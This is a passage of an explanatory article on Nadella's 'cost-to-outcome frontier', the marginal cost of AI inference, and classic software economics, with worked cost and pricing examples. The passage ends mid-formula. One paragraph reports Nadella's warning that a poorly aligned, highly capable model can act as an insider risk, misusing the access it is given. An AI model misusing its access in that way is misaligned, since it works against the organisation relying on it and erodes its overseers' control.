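# Nadella's cost-to-outcome frontier and the marginal cost of inference in software economics

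## The October 2026 letter and the cost terms behind it

Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, uses the term "cost-to-outcome frontier" for the best results a customer can get from artificial intelligence at each level of spending. The term is part of his argument that AI has changed the economics of software. For decades, software companies spent heavily on writing a program and then sold further copies at almost no extra cost. With AI, he argues, every request to a model takes computing power that somebody has to pay for. If that cost is large enough to matter, customers have a reason to ask what they got for it, and software companies have a reason to care how much each customer uses the product.

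Nadella made the argument to Microsoft's shareholders in his annual letter of October 2026. The argument relies on two technical terms, inference and token. Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a request or carry out a task, whereas training is the earlier work of producing the model. A token is the unit of text, often only part of a word, that models read and write and that suppliers use to bill for the models' use.

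### What Nadella told shareholders

Microsoft publishes the letter every year. Its web page about the 2025 edition, *A letter to shareholders*, describes the letter as a reflection on the past year and priorities for the future. Nadella addressed that edition to colleagues, customers and partners as well as shareholders. He uses the letter to present strategy and persuade readers, and the detailed accounts appear elsewhere.

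Press reports of the letter began on 22 October 2026 with Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026), published in India. A fuller account by the Indian news agency ANI followed a day later in Times of Oman's *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global adoption rises* (2026). In ANI's paraphrase, Nadella noted that "Super Intelligence" is changing the inputs and outputs of every organisation, and that inference is making marginal cost vital to software economics. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit, here one more user, request or token. Both outlets then quote Nadella as saying that "customers will increasingly measure the cost of tokens against the outcomes they produce". He called this the "cost-to-outcome" frontier and, again in ANI's paraphrase, said Microsoft is focused on optimising it.

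The sentence about customers opens with "As a result", so Nadella presents it as a consequence of the change in costs. It is less clear how strongly he described that change in the letter, since "vital" may be ANI's word. Researchers usually use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nadella writes of it moving "from experimentation to broad adoption", which fits the systems that companies are already buying, and the cost argument doesn't depend on anything more advanced.

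The letter also gave results for the financial year to June 2026. Revenue was $331.8 billion, up 18 per cent, and operating income was $155.2 billion, up 21 per cent. Revenue from Microsoft Cloud, which groups the company's online business services, was $214.4 billion, up 27 per cent. Revenue from Azure, the part of Microsoft Cloud that rents out computing power and access to AI models, grew 41 per cent and passed $100 billion for the first time. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and the other office programs, passed 30 million paid seats, or single-user subscriptions. Nadella said demand and rising efficiency gave him confidence that the company's heavy investment would pay off in the long run.

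These figures show that demand is large. They are less relevant to the cost argument because none of them measures an outcome in Nadella's sense, which is a result the customer values and can check. Revenue and seat counts show only how much customers paid and for how many users. A company can get very little from 10,000 seats and still keep paying for them until the contract comes up for renewal.

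### How the phrase took shape

Nadella made no such argument a year earlier. The 2025 letter, dated 15 October, does not contain the terms "token", "inference" or "marginal cost". In the nearest passage, he credits improvements in "silicon, systems, and models" with better performance and efficiency, and presents them as an engineering achievement of Microsoft's data centres. He does not discuss whether customers would start weighing what they spent on AI against what they got.

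By January 2026 Nadella was writing about tokens, though still from the producer's side. In a LinkedIn post on that month's quarterly results, he wrote that the key metric was "tokens per watt and per dollar". This measures how much text a data centre produces for the power and money it uses, regardless of what the text is worth to the reader. Microsoft's accompanying results statement quoted him on "pushing the frontier across our entire AI stack", where "frontier" means the leading edge of the technology.

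Nadella discussed marginal cost in June in an interview with Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, paraphrases his reasoning that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, draw on a company's data around the clock and steeply raise the marginal cost of computing. At the time, Nadella applied this reasoning to Microsoft's prices, and he expected software companies to charge a subscription for each user plus a usage fee.

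In a blog post on 23 July, which ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* quotes at length, Nadella wrote that software now has "real marginal cost for the first time" and that the key is to "optimize the cost-to-outcome frontier in real-world context". The October letter's claim is available only in paraphrase, but this post, from three months earlier, makes it in his own words and more strongly. Taken literally, "for the first time" goes too far, since online software has always needed servers and support staff, so "real" has to mean large enough to affect decisions.

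Nadella's July post recommended using the right model for each task and improving what surrounds the model, such as the information it receives and the tools it can call. ITPro placed the post in the context of months of worry among businesses about AI bills, which had grown with the move to consumption-based pricing and with "tokenmaxxing", the fashion for using as many tokens as possible.

Six days later, in Microsoft's results statement of 29 July, Nadella spoke of "advancing the frontier on the cost-to-outcome curve" (Microsoft, 2026). He used nearly the same words on the earnings call (Microsoft, 2026, transcript). On the same day Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, asked in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) how to get the best "real customer outcome per dollar invested". The October letter therefore repeated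 to shareholders a line that the company had settled on in the summer. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that Nadella developed it further in an essay about how much intelligence a task is worth.

Between January and July, Nadella changed the measure he put forward from the producer's output to the customer's result. He still used the older measure on the July call, when he told investors that Maia 200, a chip Microsoft designed, delivered 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in the company's data centres. Cheaper tokens help the customer too, but only if the number of tokens needed for each useful result does not rise enough to cancel the saving.

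### Fixed, marginal and average cost

An invented example shows how the cost terms fit together. A company sells a program that settles expense claims with the help of an AI model. Writing the program costs $1 million. This is a fixed cost, because it stays the same whether customers submit one claim or a hundred million. Settling a claim takes 20,000 tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes, and the company pays its model supplier $5 per million tokens. Each further claim therefore costs the company 10 cents, which is its marginal cost. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of claims:

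average cost = (fixed cost ÷ number of claims) + marginal cost

The average cost per claim is $1.10 at one million claims, 20 cents at ten million and 11 cents at a hundred million. It falls because the cost of writing the program is spread over more claims, but it never drops below 10 cents.

A conventional program might also cost $1 million to write but need only a tenth of a cent of server time per claim. At one million claims, its average cost is about $1.00, close to the AI program's. At a hundred million claims, it is 1.1 cents, a tenth of the AI program's. Conventional software becomes cheap per claim mainly because usage grows. Growth helps much less when a product has a substantial marginal cost, so its maker also has to reduce the cost of each request.

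Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. If both companies charge 25 cents a claim, the conventional one keeps 24.9 cents, a gross margin of 99.6 per cent, and the AI one keeps 15 cents, or 60 per cent. (Microsoft's gross margin was 67 per cent in the quarter to June 2026.) A company with a high gross margin can still lose money, because gross margin leaves out the cost of writing the program. With one million claims, the AI company takes in $250,000 and has total costs of $1.1 million.

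The 10 cents that the software company pays is a price charged by the supplier that runs the model, which complicates Nadella's argument. The supplier has fixed costs, mainly for training the model, and will try to recover them through what it charges for tokens. The "cost of tokens" that customers weigh against outcomes can therefore be well above what the extra computing costs the supplier, or below it for a time.

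A cost can also be fixed over a week but variable over a year. A supplier with idle chips pays for little more than electricity to serve one more request. Once its chips are fully occupied, it has to buy more to keep growing. Microsoft's capital spending was $41 billion in the June quarter, roughly two thirds of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Whether some of that spending counts as a marginal cost of inference depends on the period considered.

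The cost of a correct settlement also depends on how often the model succeeds. It equals the price per token times the tokens per claim, divided by the success rate. If processing a claim costs 10 cents and the model settles 88 per cent of claims correctly, each correct settlement costs 10 cents divided by 0.88, or about 11.4 cents. Lower token prices reduce this figure, as do using fewer tokens per claim and making fewer mistakes, but a price list shows only the token prices.

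### What a frontier is

Economists use "frontier" for the set of options that no other option beats on both cost and result. More exactly, an option lies on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. Suppose the claims company tests four models on the same 1,000 claims, again with invented figures:

| Model | Cost of 1,000 claims | Settled correctly | Cost per correct settlement |
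|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 | 800 | 1.3 cents |
| Medium | $40 | 900 | 4.4 cents |
| Older large (now in use) | $100 | 880 | 11.4 cents |
| Strongest | $200 | 960 | 20.8 cents |

The older large model is off the frontier because the medium model costs less and gets more claims right. Switching to the medium model would lower the company's marginal cost from 10 cents to 4 and, if the price stayed the same, raise its gross margin from 60 to 84 per cent, and no reasonable customer would object. The small, medium and strongest models are all on the frontier, so choosing among them means trading cost against accuracy.

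A company choosing among the models should compare the extra cost of each error prevented. Moving from the small model to the medium one costs $30 more and prevents 100 errors, or 30 cents an error. Moving from the medium model to the strongest costs another $160 and prevents 60 more, or about $2.67 an error. The company should therefore stop at the medium model if correcting a wrong settlement costs $1, but pay for the strongest if each mistake costs $5. The last column of the table can mislead because the small model has by far the best outcome per dollar, although it gets one claim in five wrong.

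Microsoft uses the idea in two ways. When Suleyman advises a firm to "pick a point on the curve", he means a customer's choice among existing options. When Nadella speaks of "advancing the frontier", he means a supplier adding an option that beats some of the existing ones. On the July call, he said that a small Microsoft model called MAI-Code-1-Flash was delivering quality comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in Excel at significantly lower cost. If so, GPT-5.6 was no longer on the frontier for that work. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and Nadella limited it to "the most common tasks". Each kind of task has its own frontier, so a model that is a poor buy for tidying a spreadsheet may be the only one that can handle a difficult audit.

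"Frontier" has an unrelated sense in the AI industry, where a frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Nadella uses both senses, and in the October letter he also wrote of a "frontier ecosystem", meaning the developers and partner companies that build on Microsoft's technology. For a simple task, a small, cheap model can be on the cost-to-outcome frontier while a frontier model is well off it.

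## The traditional view: one more copy of software costs almost nothing

Nadella's claim that software now has a real marginal cost goes against the account of the industry that economists worked out in the 1990s, when most programs still came on disks. Shapiro and Varian's *Information Rules* (1998) set out that account for managers. They counted anything that can be digitised as information, so a spreadsheet program followed the same rules as a film or a newspaper. They wrote that information is "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce", as quoted in a reader's online highlights of the book (diasyrmus, *Information Rules*).

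A software producer spends nearly all the money on the first copy, and most of that spending is sunk, so the producer cannot recover it if the product fails. Each later copy costs roughly the same small amount, and production has "no significant capacity constraints", according to *The Information Economy*, a set of course slides (Varian, 1998). A software company in 1998 needed only more disks to double its output, while a carmaker might have needed another factory.

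Economics textbooks had long assumed a fixed cost and zero marginal cost for convenience. In his 2001 survey *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian pointed out that this assumption rarely fits physical products, because nearly every factory runs into capacity limits, but he called it "the baseline case" for information goods.

### Average cost at three sizes

In symbols, the earlier formula for average cost is F/n + c, with n for the number of users. Take a program that costs $10 million to write and 50 cents per user to supply:

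| Users | Fixed cost per user | Marginal cost per user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000.00 | $0.50 | $1,000.50 |
| 1 million | $10.00 | $0.50 | $10.50 |
| 100 million | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

The 50 cents is a negligible part of the average cost at 10,000 users. At 100 million it is five sixths of the average cost, and the company spends $50 million on serving users, compared with $10 million on writing the program. The two amounts are equal at F/c, or 20 million users.

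*Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods* (Jones and Mendelson, 2011) defines an information good as one whose unit cost is negligible compared with each unit's share of the development cost. The program in the table meets this definition with a million users but not with 100 million. Marginal costs can therefore make up most of the total cost of a very successful product. Its owner may still not care, because 50 cents is very little if the user pays $50.

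In *Digital Economics*, a review of two decades of research, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) argue that a marginal cost of zero does not by itself change the economics very much. Buyers still purchase less as the price rises, and the seller still looks for the most profitable price. With no cost per copy, that is the price at which selling one more copy would add nothing to revenue, because the price cut needed to sell it would cancel the gain. Goldfarb and Tucker consider it more important that digital goods are non-rival, which means that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. It also means that anyone can make a perfect copy, including people who paid nothing towards the first one, unless the law or a technical barrier prevents it.

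### Why price follows what buyers will pay

A company with these costs can't sensibly set its price by adding a margin to the cost of a unit. The average cost of the $10 million program is $10.50 if a million people buy it and $3.83 if three million do, but the number of buyers depends on the price. A company that charged only the marginal cost of 50 cents would never recover the $10 million. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, concluded that cost-based pricing "makes little sense" for such goods and that sellers should look at what the product is worth to different buyers.

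*Pricing Information* (1998), another set of course slides, uses the example of Quicken, a household accounting program. Suppose one million people would pay $60 for it and another two million would pay only $20. Revenue is $60 million at either price, because only the first group buys at $60 and all three million buy at $20. If the seller could charge each group what it is willing to pay, revenue would be $100 million, or $40 million more. Serving all three million at 50 cents a user would cost only $1.5 million, so the seller has much more to gain from charging the groups different prices than from cutting the cost of a copy.

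This reasoning works only while nobody else sells the same thing. According to *Pricing Information*, the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disk containing the New York directory in 1986. ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance then entered the market, using workers in China paid $3.50 a day, and sold their disks for about $200 at first. Competition pushed the price down to marginal cost. Because the listings were the same and the money for compiling them had already been spent, each seller gained by undercutting any price above the cost of pressing a disk. *Pricing Information* concludes that a market with such costs can last only if it has a dominant firm or if sellers offer different products.

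In the traditional view, a low marginal cost left a wide gap between the cost of a copy and its value to the buyer, and competition determined how much of that gap the seller kept. Writing software therefore did not guarantee high profits.

### Seats, free users and versions

Several habits of the software business follow from these costs, the simplest of which is charging a flat price per seat. When another hour of use costs the seller next to nothing, charging by usage mainly discourages customers from using the product, and the seller has to track usage and handle billing disputes. The seller can also ignore differences in how much customers use the program. If a typical user costs 50 cents a year and a very heavy one costs ten times as much, a seller charging $100 a year makes at least $95 on each.

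A free tier depends more directly on the cost per user. Suppose one user in 20 pays $100 for the product. Each paying customer then has to cover the cost of 19 free users. At 50 cents per user, that comes to $9.50, which is cheap advertising. At $5 per user, the free users would cost $95, and serving the paying customer would use up the remaining $5.

Free products are often the most basic version in a range. In an example from Varian's 2001 survey, Yahoo gave away share prices that were 20 minutes old and charged $9.95 a month for current ones. Yahoo saved little or nothing by delaying the free prices. It delayed them so that traders, who needed current prices, would identify themselves by paying.

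Shapiro and Varian (1998) show how to price such a range in *Versioning*, notes written to accompany their book. In their example, a seller of information has 100 customers. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 for immediate information or $40 for delayed information. The other 60 are patient and would pay $50 or $30. The best single price is $50 for the immediate version, which everyone buys, for a total of $5,000. With two versions, the seller can charge $30 for the delayed one, which the patient customers will buy. The impatient customers value that version at $40, so buying it would give them a $10 gain. They will choose the immediate version only if it gives them at least the same gain, so its price can't exceed $90. Forty sales at $90 and 60 at $30 bring in $5,400.

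Shapiro and Varian leave out the cost of serving a customer in this example. If it is $25, selling both versions earns $5,400 less $2,500, or $2,900. Selling only to the impatient customers at $100 earns $4,000 less $1,000, or $3,000. Turning the patient customers away becomes more profitable once the cost passes about $23 a customer, even though they still pay more than that, because offering them a cheap version forces the seller to lower the price of the expensive one.

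### Bundles and the cost that defeats them

Bundling means selling several products together at one price, as Microsoft does with its office programs. In Goldfarb and Tucker's example, one buyer values an action film at $10 and a romance at $2, and another buyer values them the other way around. If the seller offers the films separately, the best price is $10 each. Each buyer then takes one film, and revenue is $20. But both buyers value the pair at $12, so a bundle at that price brings in $24.

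When supplying a film is free, the bundle earns more because it also sells each buyer the film they hardly want. If each film costs c to supply, separate sales earn 20 − 2c, since the seller supplies two films, and the bundle earns 24 − 4c, since the seller supplies four. The bundle then earns more only if c is below $2, the value each buyer puts on the less attractive film. At a cost of $3 per film, the seller makes $14 from separate sales and $12 from the bundle.

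Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods* (1999) extended the argument to bundles of hundreds or thousands of products. A seller can predict what a person will pay for a large collection much more easily than what they will pay for one product, because likes and dislikes average out if people's tastes for the different products are largely independent. Suppose buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly between zero and $1. A seller of a single product earns the most by charging 50 cents. Half the buyers purchase, so revenue is 25 cents per potential buyer. In a very large bundle, nearly everyone's average valuation is close to 50 cents a product, so the seller can charge just under that and sell to almost everyone, which nearly doubles the revenue per product.

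A marginal cost reduces this advantage and eventually reverses it. If each product has a marginal cost of c dollars, selling separately earns (1 − c)²/4 per potential buyer, while the very large bundle earns ½ − c. The bundle therefore earns less when the cost is above about 41 cents. For a bundle of only two products, Bakos and Brynjolfsson put the limit at 14 cents. They also consider products that 99 per cent of people don't want at all, for which a cost of 0.41 cents makes bundling unprofitable.

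The last case is probably the closest to a large software package, since most people never use most of its features. But the theory assumes that the seller pays for every item in the bundle, as if each buyer received a physical object, whereas a software feature that nobody opens costs almost nothing to run. Software bundles are therefore safer for the seller than the formula implies, as long as people ignore the features they don't value. But a customer who has already paid for the bundle has no reason to limit their use, and may use an expensive feature for jobs that are worth less than they cost the seller.

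Bundles also protect the companies that sell them. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1998), in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet*, found that a large bundler can drive an established rival out of business, but that the effect is limited for physical goods because their marginal costs are significant. According to Varian's survey, Sun Microsystems gave StarOffice away when it entered the market against Microsoft Office, because it needed a price that low to make headway.

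### Growth before profit

The average-cost table also shows why software companies so often chose growth over early profit. With a million users, the $10 million program costs $10.50 a user. For a new rival with an equally good program but only 100,000 users, the average cost is $100.50. The larger company can therefore make money at a price of $20, while the rival would lose heavily at that price. Being the largest is worth so much that companies will accept losses to get there. Varian cites Amazon, which kept its prices low while it built market share because it believed, "rightly or wrongly", that scale mattered greatly in online shopping. Customers gained from those prices, and he thought such competition could spare them much of the harm usually expected from a monopoly.

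Many programs also become more useful as more people adopt them, because users can exchange files and help each other. This strengthens the largest seller's position for reasons unrelated to cost. But VisiCalc and Lotus each once dominated spreadsheets, WordStar and WordPerfect each once dominated word processing, and all four lost their lead. Varian's explanation is that a cost advantage at one moment matters less in a market growing by 40 per cent a year.

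A higher marginal cost weakens the advantage of size. In the example, a company with 100 million users has an average cost of 60 cents per user, 40 per cent less than the $1 for a company with 20 million. If each user cost $20 to serve, the averages would be $20.10 and $20.50, a difference of 2 per cent. The larger company could still have an advantage if its size let it buy computing more cheaply or keep its machines busier, but spreading the cost of writing the program over more users would no longer be enough to give it one.

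### Hosting, support and selling

The claim that another copy costs almost nothing was most accurate for boxed software. *Pricing Information* gave Microsoft's 1998 profit margin as 92 per cent. The margin was this high partly because customers ran the programs on their own computers and paid for the electricity. They often paid for much more than that. Varian cites a study of enterprise resource planning systems, which large companies use to manage their accounts, stock and staff records. Installing one cost eleven times the price of the software, including new equipment, consultants and training.

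Cloud software, which customers use over the internet, moved the cost of running the program to the seller. Casado and Bornstein (2020), in *The New Business of AI (and How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*, note that most software companies pay large monthly bills to Amazon or Microsoft for computing. They put the usual gross margin of cloud software companies at 60 to 80 per cent or more, based on a selection of listed companies. A 2021 KeyBanc Capital Markets survey of 354 private companies, cited in Educative's *Difference between AI and traditional software products part II*, found similar gross margins of about 80 per cent, or 68 to 75 per cent after counting the cost of helping customers use the product.

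Well before generative AI, a cloud software company might spend 25 to 32 cents of each dollar of revenue on supplying and supporting its product. Companies that take card payments also give the card processor a small share of each sale. These costs are more than "almost nothing", but some of them aren't marginal, since a company needs a minimum of servers and support staff however few customers it has. Gross margins don't separate these fixed costs from marginal ones.

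Selling the product adds further costs, which gross margin excludes. Acquisition Talk's *How AI/ML margins differ from traditional software* (2022), a blog post about a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes software as having low direct costs but very high spending on sales, administration and development. Whether selling counts as a marginal cost depends on whether the unit is a user or a customer company. An employee who joins a company that already has the software adds almost nothing to the seller's costs, but winning another corporate customer can take months of a salesperson's time.

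Cloud companies kept the pricing practices of the boxed-software era, charging by the seat, giving away free versions and selling bundles. They could do this because hosting a user cost little compared with the price, the cost was fairly predictable, and heavy users did not usually cost enough more than occasional ones to justify a separate price.

### An early argument about AI companies

Before chatbots became popular, investors were already questioning whether AI companies fitted this pattern. In December 2019, Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, listed AI, the move to the cloud and new ways of selling among the trends pushing software margins down. He was concerned that many AI companies had separate data and a separate model for each customer, which added computing and data costs to every sale.

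Casado and Bornstein developed the point two months later, writing as investors in AI companies for founders who might want their firm's money. They said AI companies often had gross margins of 50 to 60 per cent, lower than those of cloud software companies but higher than the 30 to 50 per cent of service businesses such as consultancies. Many spent 25 per cent or more of their revenue on cloud computing, and many spent up to 10 to 15 per cent on cleaning and labelling training data. Some also needed people to check or complete the models' work as it happened.

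Their explanation is close to Nadella's. Either a machine or a person has to deal with each input to an AI product, so the cost of running it rises with the amount of data it handles. Casado and Bornstein argued that companies that cut spending on staff tended to spend more on computing, and vice versa. They expected both costs to improve but thought neither was likely to fall to the near-zero level they associated with cloud software. They advised founders to plan for high variable costs rather than wait for scale or better technology to solve the problem.

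The evidence was thin. The figures for AI companies came from "several interviews with founders of AI startups", and the authors called the pattern anecdotal. Their ranges for AI and ordinary cloud software also meet at 60 per cent. To show that hardware would struggle to keep up, they compared a 300,000-fold rise since 2012 in the computing used to train the most advanced models with a roughly fourfold rise in the number of transistors on Nvidia's chips. But growth in training is weak evidence of what it costs to answer one more request.

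Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI* called the argument "myopic". It attributed high infrastructure costs to immature technology and predicted that better hardware and software would lower them within investors' five-to-seven-year horizon. Determined AI also had a commercial interest, since it sold AI infrastructure. Its objection matters more than its forecast because the company accepted that AI was expensive to run in 2020 and disputed only that it would stay that way.

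The products in this dispute differed from those Nadella is writing about. Much of the cost in 2020 came from adapting a model to each customer and paying people to label data. A company that now rents a general-purpose model can avoid much of that work, but it pays for every token. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor guide to the margins of AI products today, even if the argument about variable cost still holds.

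### What would make the old habits fail

To change how software is sold, inference would have to be expensive relative to the price of the product. An AI feature that costs $2 per user per month would give a company that charges $200 a seat little reason to raise its prices, but it could force a company with 19 free users for every customer who pays $20 to end its free tier. Bundles would be especially exposed if they included a feature that is expensive to run and that most people value only slightly but use because they have already paid for it.

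The cost would also have to vary a lot between customers. Suppose a company charges $30 a month, nine users out of ten cost it $2 each, and the tenth runs AI agents all day and costs $100. The company collects $300 and spends $118, a gross margin of 61 per cent, so the flat price seems to work. But a rival that charges by use could charge each light user $4. If all nine left, the first company would keep only the customer who pays $30 and costs $100. Metering was a nuisance when usage cost nothing, but it would now help a company avoid being left with the most expensive customers.

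Goldfarb and Tucker's distinction between rival and non-rival goods helps explain why more users of an AI product can mean more computing. A trained model is non-rival, because its owner can copy it as cheaply as any other file. Processor time is rival, because a chip working at its limit for one customer can't take another's request without slowing down or making someone wait. AI products therefore combine an information good with something closer to a factory, which has the capacity limits that Shapiro and Varian thought information goods didn't have.

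Companies could still offer different versions of a product even if all of this were true, because versioning depends on differences between buyers. It might even make more sense than before, since a company that answers its free users with a small model spends less on them, whereas Yahoo saved little or nothing by delaying the share prices it displayed.

Finally, the cost would have to last. A company that expects the cost of serving a user to halve every year can run a free tier or an underpriced bundle at a loss for a while, as companies did when racing to become the largest. If it is right about the cost, and users don't respond by using much more computing, these practices will become profitable again without any change in its prices.

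## Nadella's view: buy as much intelligence as the task is worth

A company that pays for AI by the token has to judge whether each use is worth its price. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay for such companies published on 6 December, Nadella (2026) argues that a company should decide how much intelligence to buy for a task by asking what the task is worth. He uses "intelligence" to mean AI capability that a company can buy in larger or smaller amounts, either by choosing a stronger model or by having a model work longer before it answers.

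### Building intelligence and building with it

Nadella separates building intelligence, which means making models more capable, from building with it, which means using models to get something of value at a reasonable cost. He says the debate about how fast developers should make models more capable, while they know so little about keeping them safe, is the right one to have, but he doesn't pursue it. The rest of the essay is about building with intelligence, where he measures progress by the cost-to-outcome frontier.

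His reason is that "intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it." Like a steel mill's coal bill, a company's token bill shows how much of an input it used, but not whether customers got anything worth having.

Nadella argues that models keep improving while most business tasks stay as hard as they were. His example is a trade claim, a type of payment dispute between companies that do business with each other, which doesn't become more complex when a stronger model comes out. Once a cheap model handles nearly all of these claims correctly, a stronger one has almost no errors left to prevent. He writes that many well-defined business tasks have already reached this point and supports this with examples from Microsoft and its customers, including a claims system at Unilever.

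If he is right, a company that uses the strongest model for everything pays for capability that most of its tasks don't benefit from. A competitor that buys only what each task needs gets the same results for less and can spend the savings on its hardest problems. By the same reasoning, a company should still buy the strongest model available when a task is difficult and a mistake would be expensive.

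Nadella also considers risks that don't appear on the token bill. He warns that a very capable model that is not properly aligned, and so may not do what its users intend, can become an insider risk, like an employee who misuses their access. According to Constantin, Nadella admitted in October that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale. He also describes a "Reverse Information Paradox", which Kanchwala, in *You Pay For Intelligence Twice*, summarises as companies paying fees for AI and also exposing what they know.

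Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business*, remarks that the framework will sound familiar to anyone who manages a budget and points out that Microsoft sells the tools for switching between models. The general advice is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which few people would object to. But Nadella could be wrong that stronger models add little on many tasks, or that companies can measure outcomes well enough to identify those tasks.

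### The five steps

Nadella turns the argument into a five-step method. A company starts from the outcome it wants, regardless of its current workflow. It then tries the most capable model it can get. Price hardly matters at first, because the company runs only a few cases to see what goes wrong. If even the strongest model fails, the fault may lie in the information it was given or in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The company keeps the traces, which are records of what the model did.

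Next, the company writes evals, or repeatable tests, based on business results. For expense claims, an eval could be 500 past claims, each with its correct settlement. Nadella wants evals to reward reliability as well as capability. A model that correctly settles a difficult claim on three attempts out of five is capable but unreliable.

The company then looks for the cheapest system that passes. This might be a smaller model, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) that the company tunes on its own traces, or conventional software that calls a model only where the work needs judgement. It might also be a decision engine, Nadella's term for a small, fast classifier that picks from a fixed set of options.

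The fourth step is routing, or sending each request to the model that suits its difficulty and stakes. A decision engine sends routine claims to a small model and unusual ones to a frontier model. Nadella says he no longer picks models himself and mostly chooses an effort level, which sets how much work the model does. He expects software to take over that choice too.

The last step is to keep improving the system using evidence from each run, and to check whether the next run gives a better result or the same result for less money. When a developer releases a new frontier model, the company can test it immediately on its existing evals. It may adopt the model, then drop it two days later after finding a way to get the same result by giving a smaller model better information.

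The method also lets companies test whether they depend too heavily on one model. Nadella said in a September podcast that a company is locked in to a model if its eval results collapse when it replaces that model (林, 2026, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*). At the end of the December essay, according to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉揭示AI竞争新逻辑* (2026), he predicts that access to strong models will stop setting companies apart, because competitors that use the same models in the same way may get the same answers. He expects their advantage to come from evals, context and feedback that no model supplier can copy.

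In one sentence of the essay, Nadella counts AI use "without a clear path to an outcome" as a cost rather than an asset. Taken strictly, this would rule out the first step of his own method, since a company trying out the strongest model doesn't yet know whether it will lead to an outcome. The sentence makes more sense as a warning against use that produces neither a result nor any knowledge. A failed experiment can still leave the company with traces and a better eval.

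### New inputs, new outputs

In the October letter, according to Times of Oman's paraphrase, Nadella claimed that "Super Intelligence" is changing every organisation's inputs and outputs. His other statements help to explain this claim. At Davos in January, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune, he said that companies would be stuck without "a new production function". In economics, a production function relates the inputs a company uses to the most it can produce with them.

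A company that used to buy staff time, equipment and software licences now also buys tokens, in amounts that depend on how much work it gives the models. On Microsoft's July earnings call, Nadella told investors that models "are an input", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, and spoke of customers building "human capital" and "token capital". According to Fast Company Middle East, one of his essays makes a similar pairing of people's judgement, relationships and ingenuity with the AI capability that organisations build and own. The word "capital" fits evals, traces and tuned models, which remain useful after the run that produced them, but not the tokens themselves, which a company uses up.

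For Nadella, the change in outputs goes beyond making the same things more cheaply. He argues that companies designed many workflows around limits on people's time and attention, and that cheap intelligence lets them reconsider that design.

Suppose an auditor takes ten minutes to check an expense claim, at a cost of $5, and one claim in 50 contains an error worth $100. A check saves $2 on average, less than it costs, so the company checks only the largest claims and relies on managers' signatures and a monthly report for the rest. If a model can find the same errors for 2 cents a claim, the company can afford to check every claim. It can then drop the signatures and the report, instead of just automating the old workflow to get the report faster. By checking each purchase as the employee makes it, the company can prevent errors that it used to discover weeks later or never.

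People's time remains scarce in the new design. If the model flags 30 of every 1,000 claims and the auditor checks each one, the auditor's time costs $150 and the model costs $20. Twenty of the flags are real errors and ten are false alarms. Halving the false alarms would save the company $25, compared with $10 from halving the price of tokens.

Nadella expects more work like these extra checks to become worthwhile. As the cost of each outcome falls, he writes in a passage that Estrada quotes, "work that was never worth doing starts to pay for itself". He connects this with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. This is the most speculative part of the essay, because he names no company that has redesigned a workflow this way.

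### Stigler's buyer

Nadella borrows his central question from *The Economics of Information* (1961), in which the economist George Stigler wanted to explain why sellers charge different prices for the same thing and how long a buyer should look for a better one. In one of his examples, 27 Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. A buyer who knew every price would go to the cheapest dealer, but finding out takes time, which Stigler considered the main cost of searching. The buyer should therefore keep collecting quotes until the expected saving from one more no longer covers the cost of getting it.

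The calculation is easiest when prices are spread evenly over a range. If the range is $100 wide, the lowest of n quotes is on average 100/(n + 1) dollars above the bottom of the range. Going from n quotes to n + 1 therefore saves

100/(n + 1) − 100/(n + 2) = 100/((n + 1)(n + 2))

| Quotes | Average lowest price, above the bottom of the range | Saving from the latest quote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | – |
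| 2 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 3 | $25.00 | $8.33 |
| 4 | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $16.67 | $3.33 |

If each quote costs $4 to obtain, the buyer stops after four because a fifth isn't worth the cost, even though a cheaper seller probably exists.

Searching saves the buyer more when prices vary more and when the buyer is spending more. If the range were $200 wide, the buyer in the example should get six quotes. With the original range, a buyer who wanted ten of the item should get 15 quotes, because each dollar off the price saves $10. Each further quote still saves less on average than the one before, and Stigler showed that this holds for any distribution of prices. With the Chevrolets, if the prices followed a normal curve, a second quote would save about $24 on average, a third about $12 and a fourth about $8.

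Nadella applies the same reasoning to intelligence instead of price quotes. A company can keep buying more intelligence for a task, but at some point the improvement no longer covers the cost. Stigler's result also explains the advice to spend most "where outcomes vary and stakes are high".

### A rule for choosing between models

Nadella makes the comparison in words and gives no formula. The rule below is a reconstruction of his idea.

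Let V be the value to the company when the AI completes a task successfully, L the loss when it fails, p the probability of success and c the cost of the attempt. The expected gain from one attempt is

pV − (1 − p)L − c = p(V + L) − L − c

Now compare a cheap model, with success rate p₁ and cost c₁, with a dearer one that has p₂ and c₂. The lone L is the same for both and cancels out, so the dearer model is the better buy if

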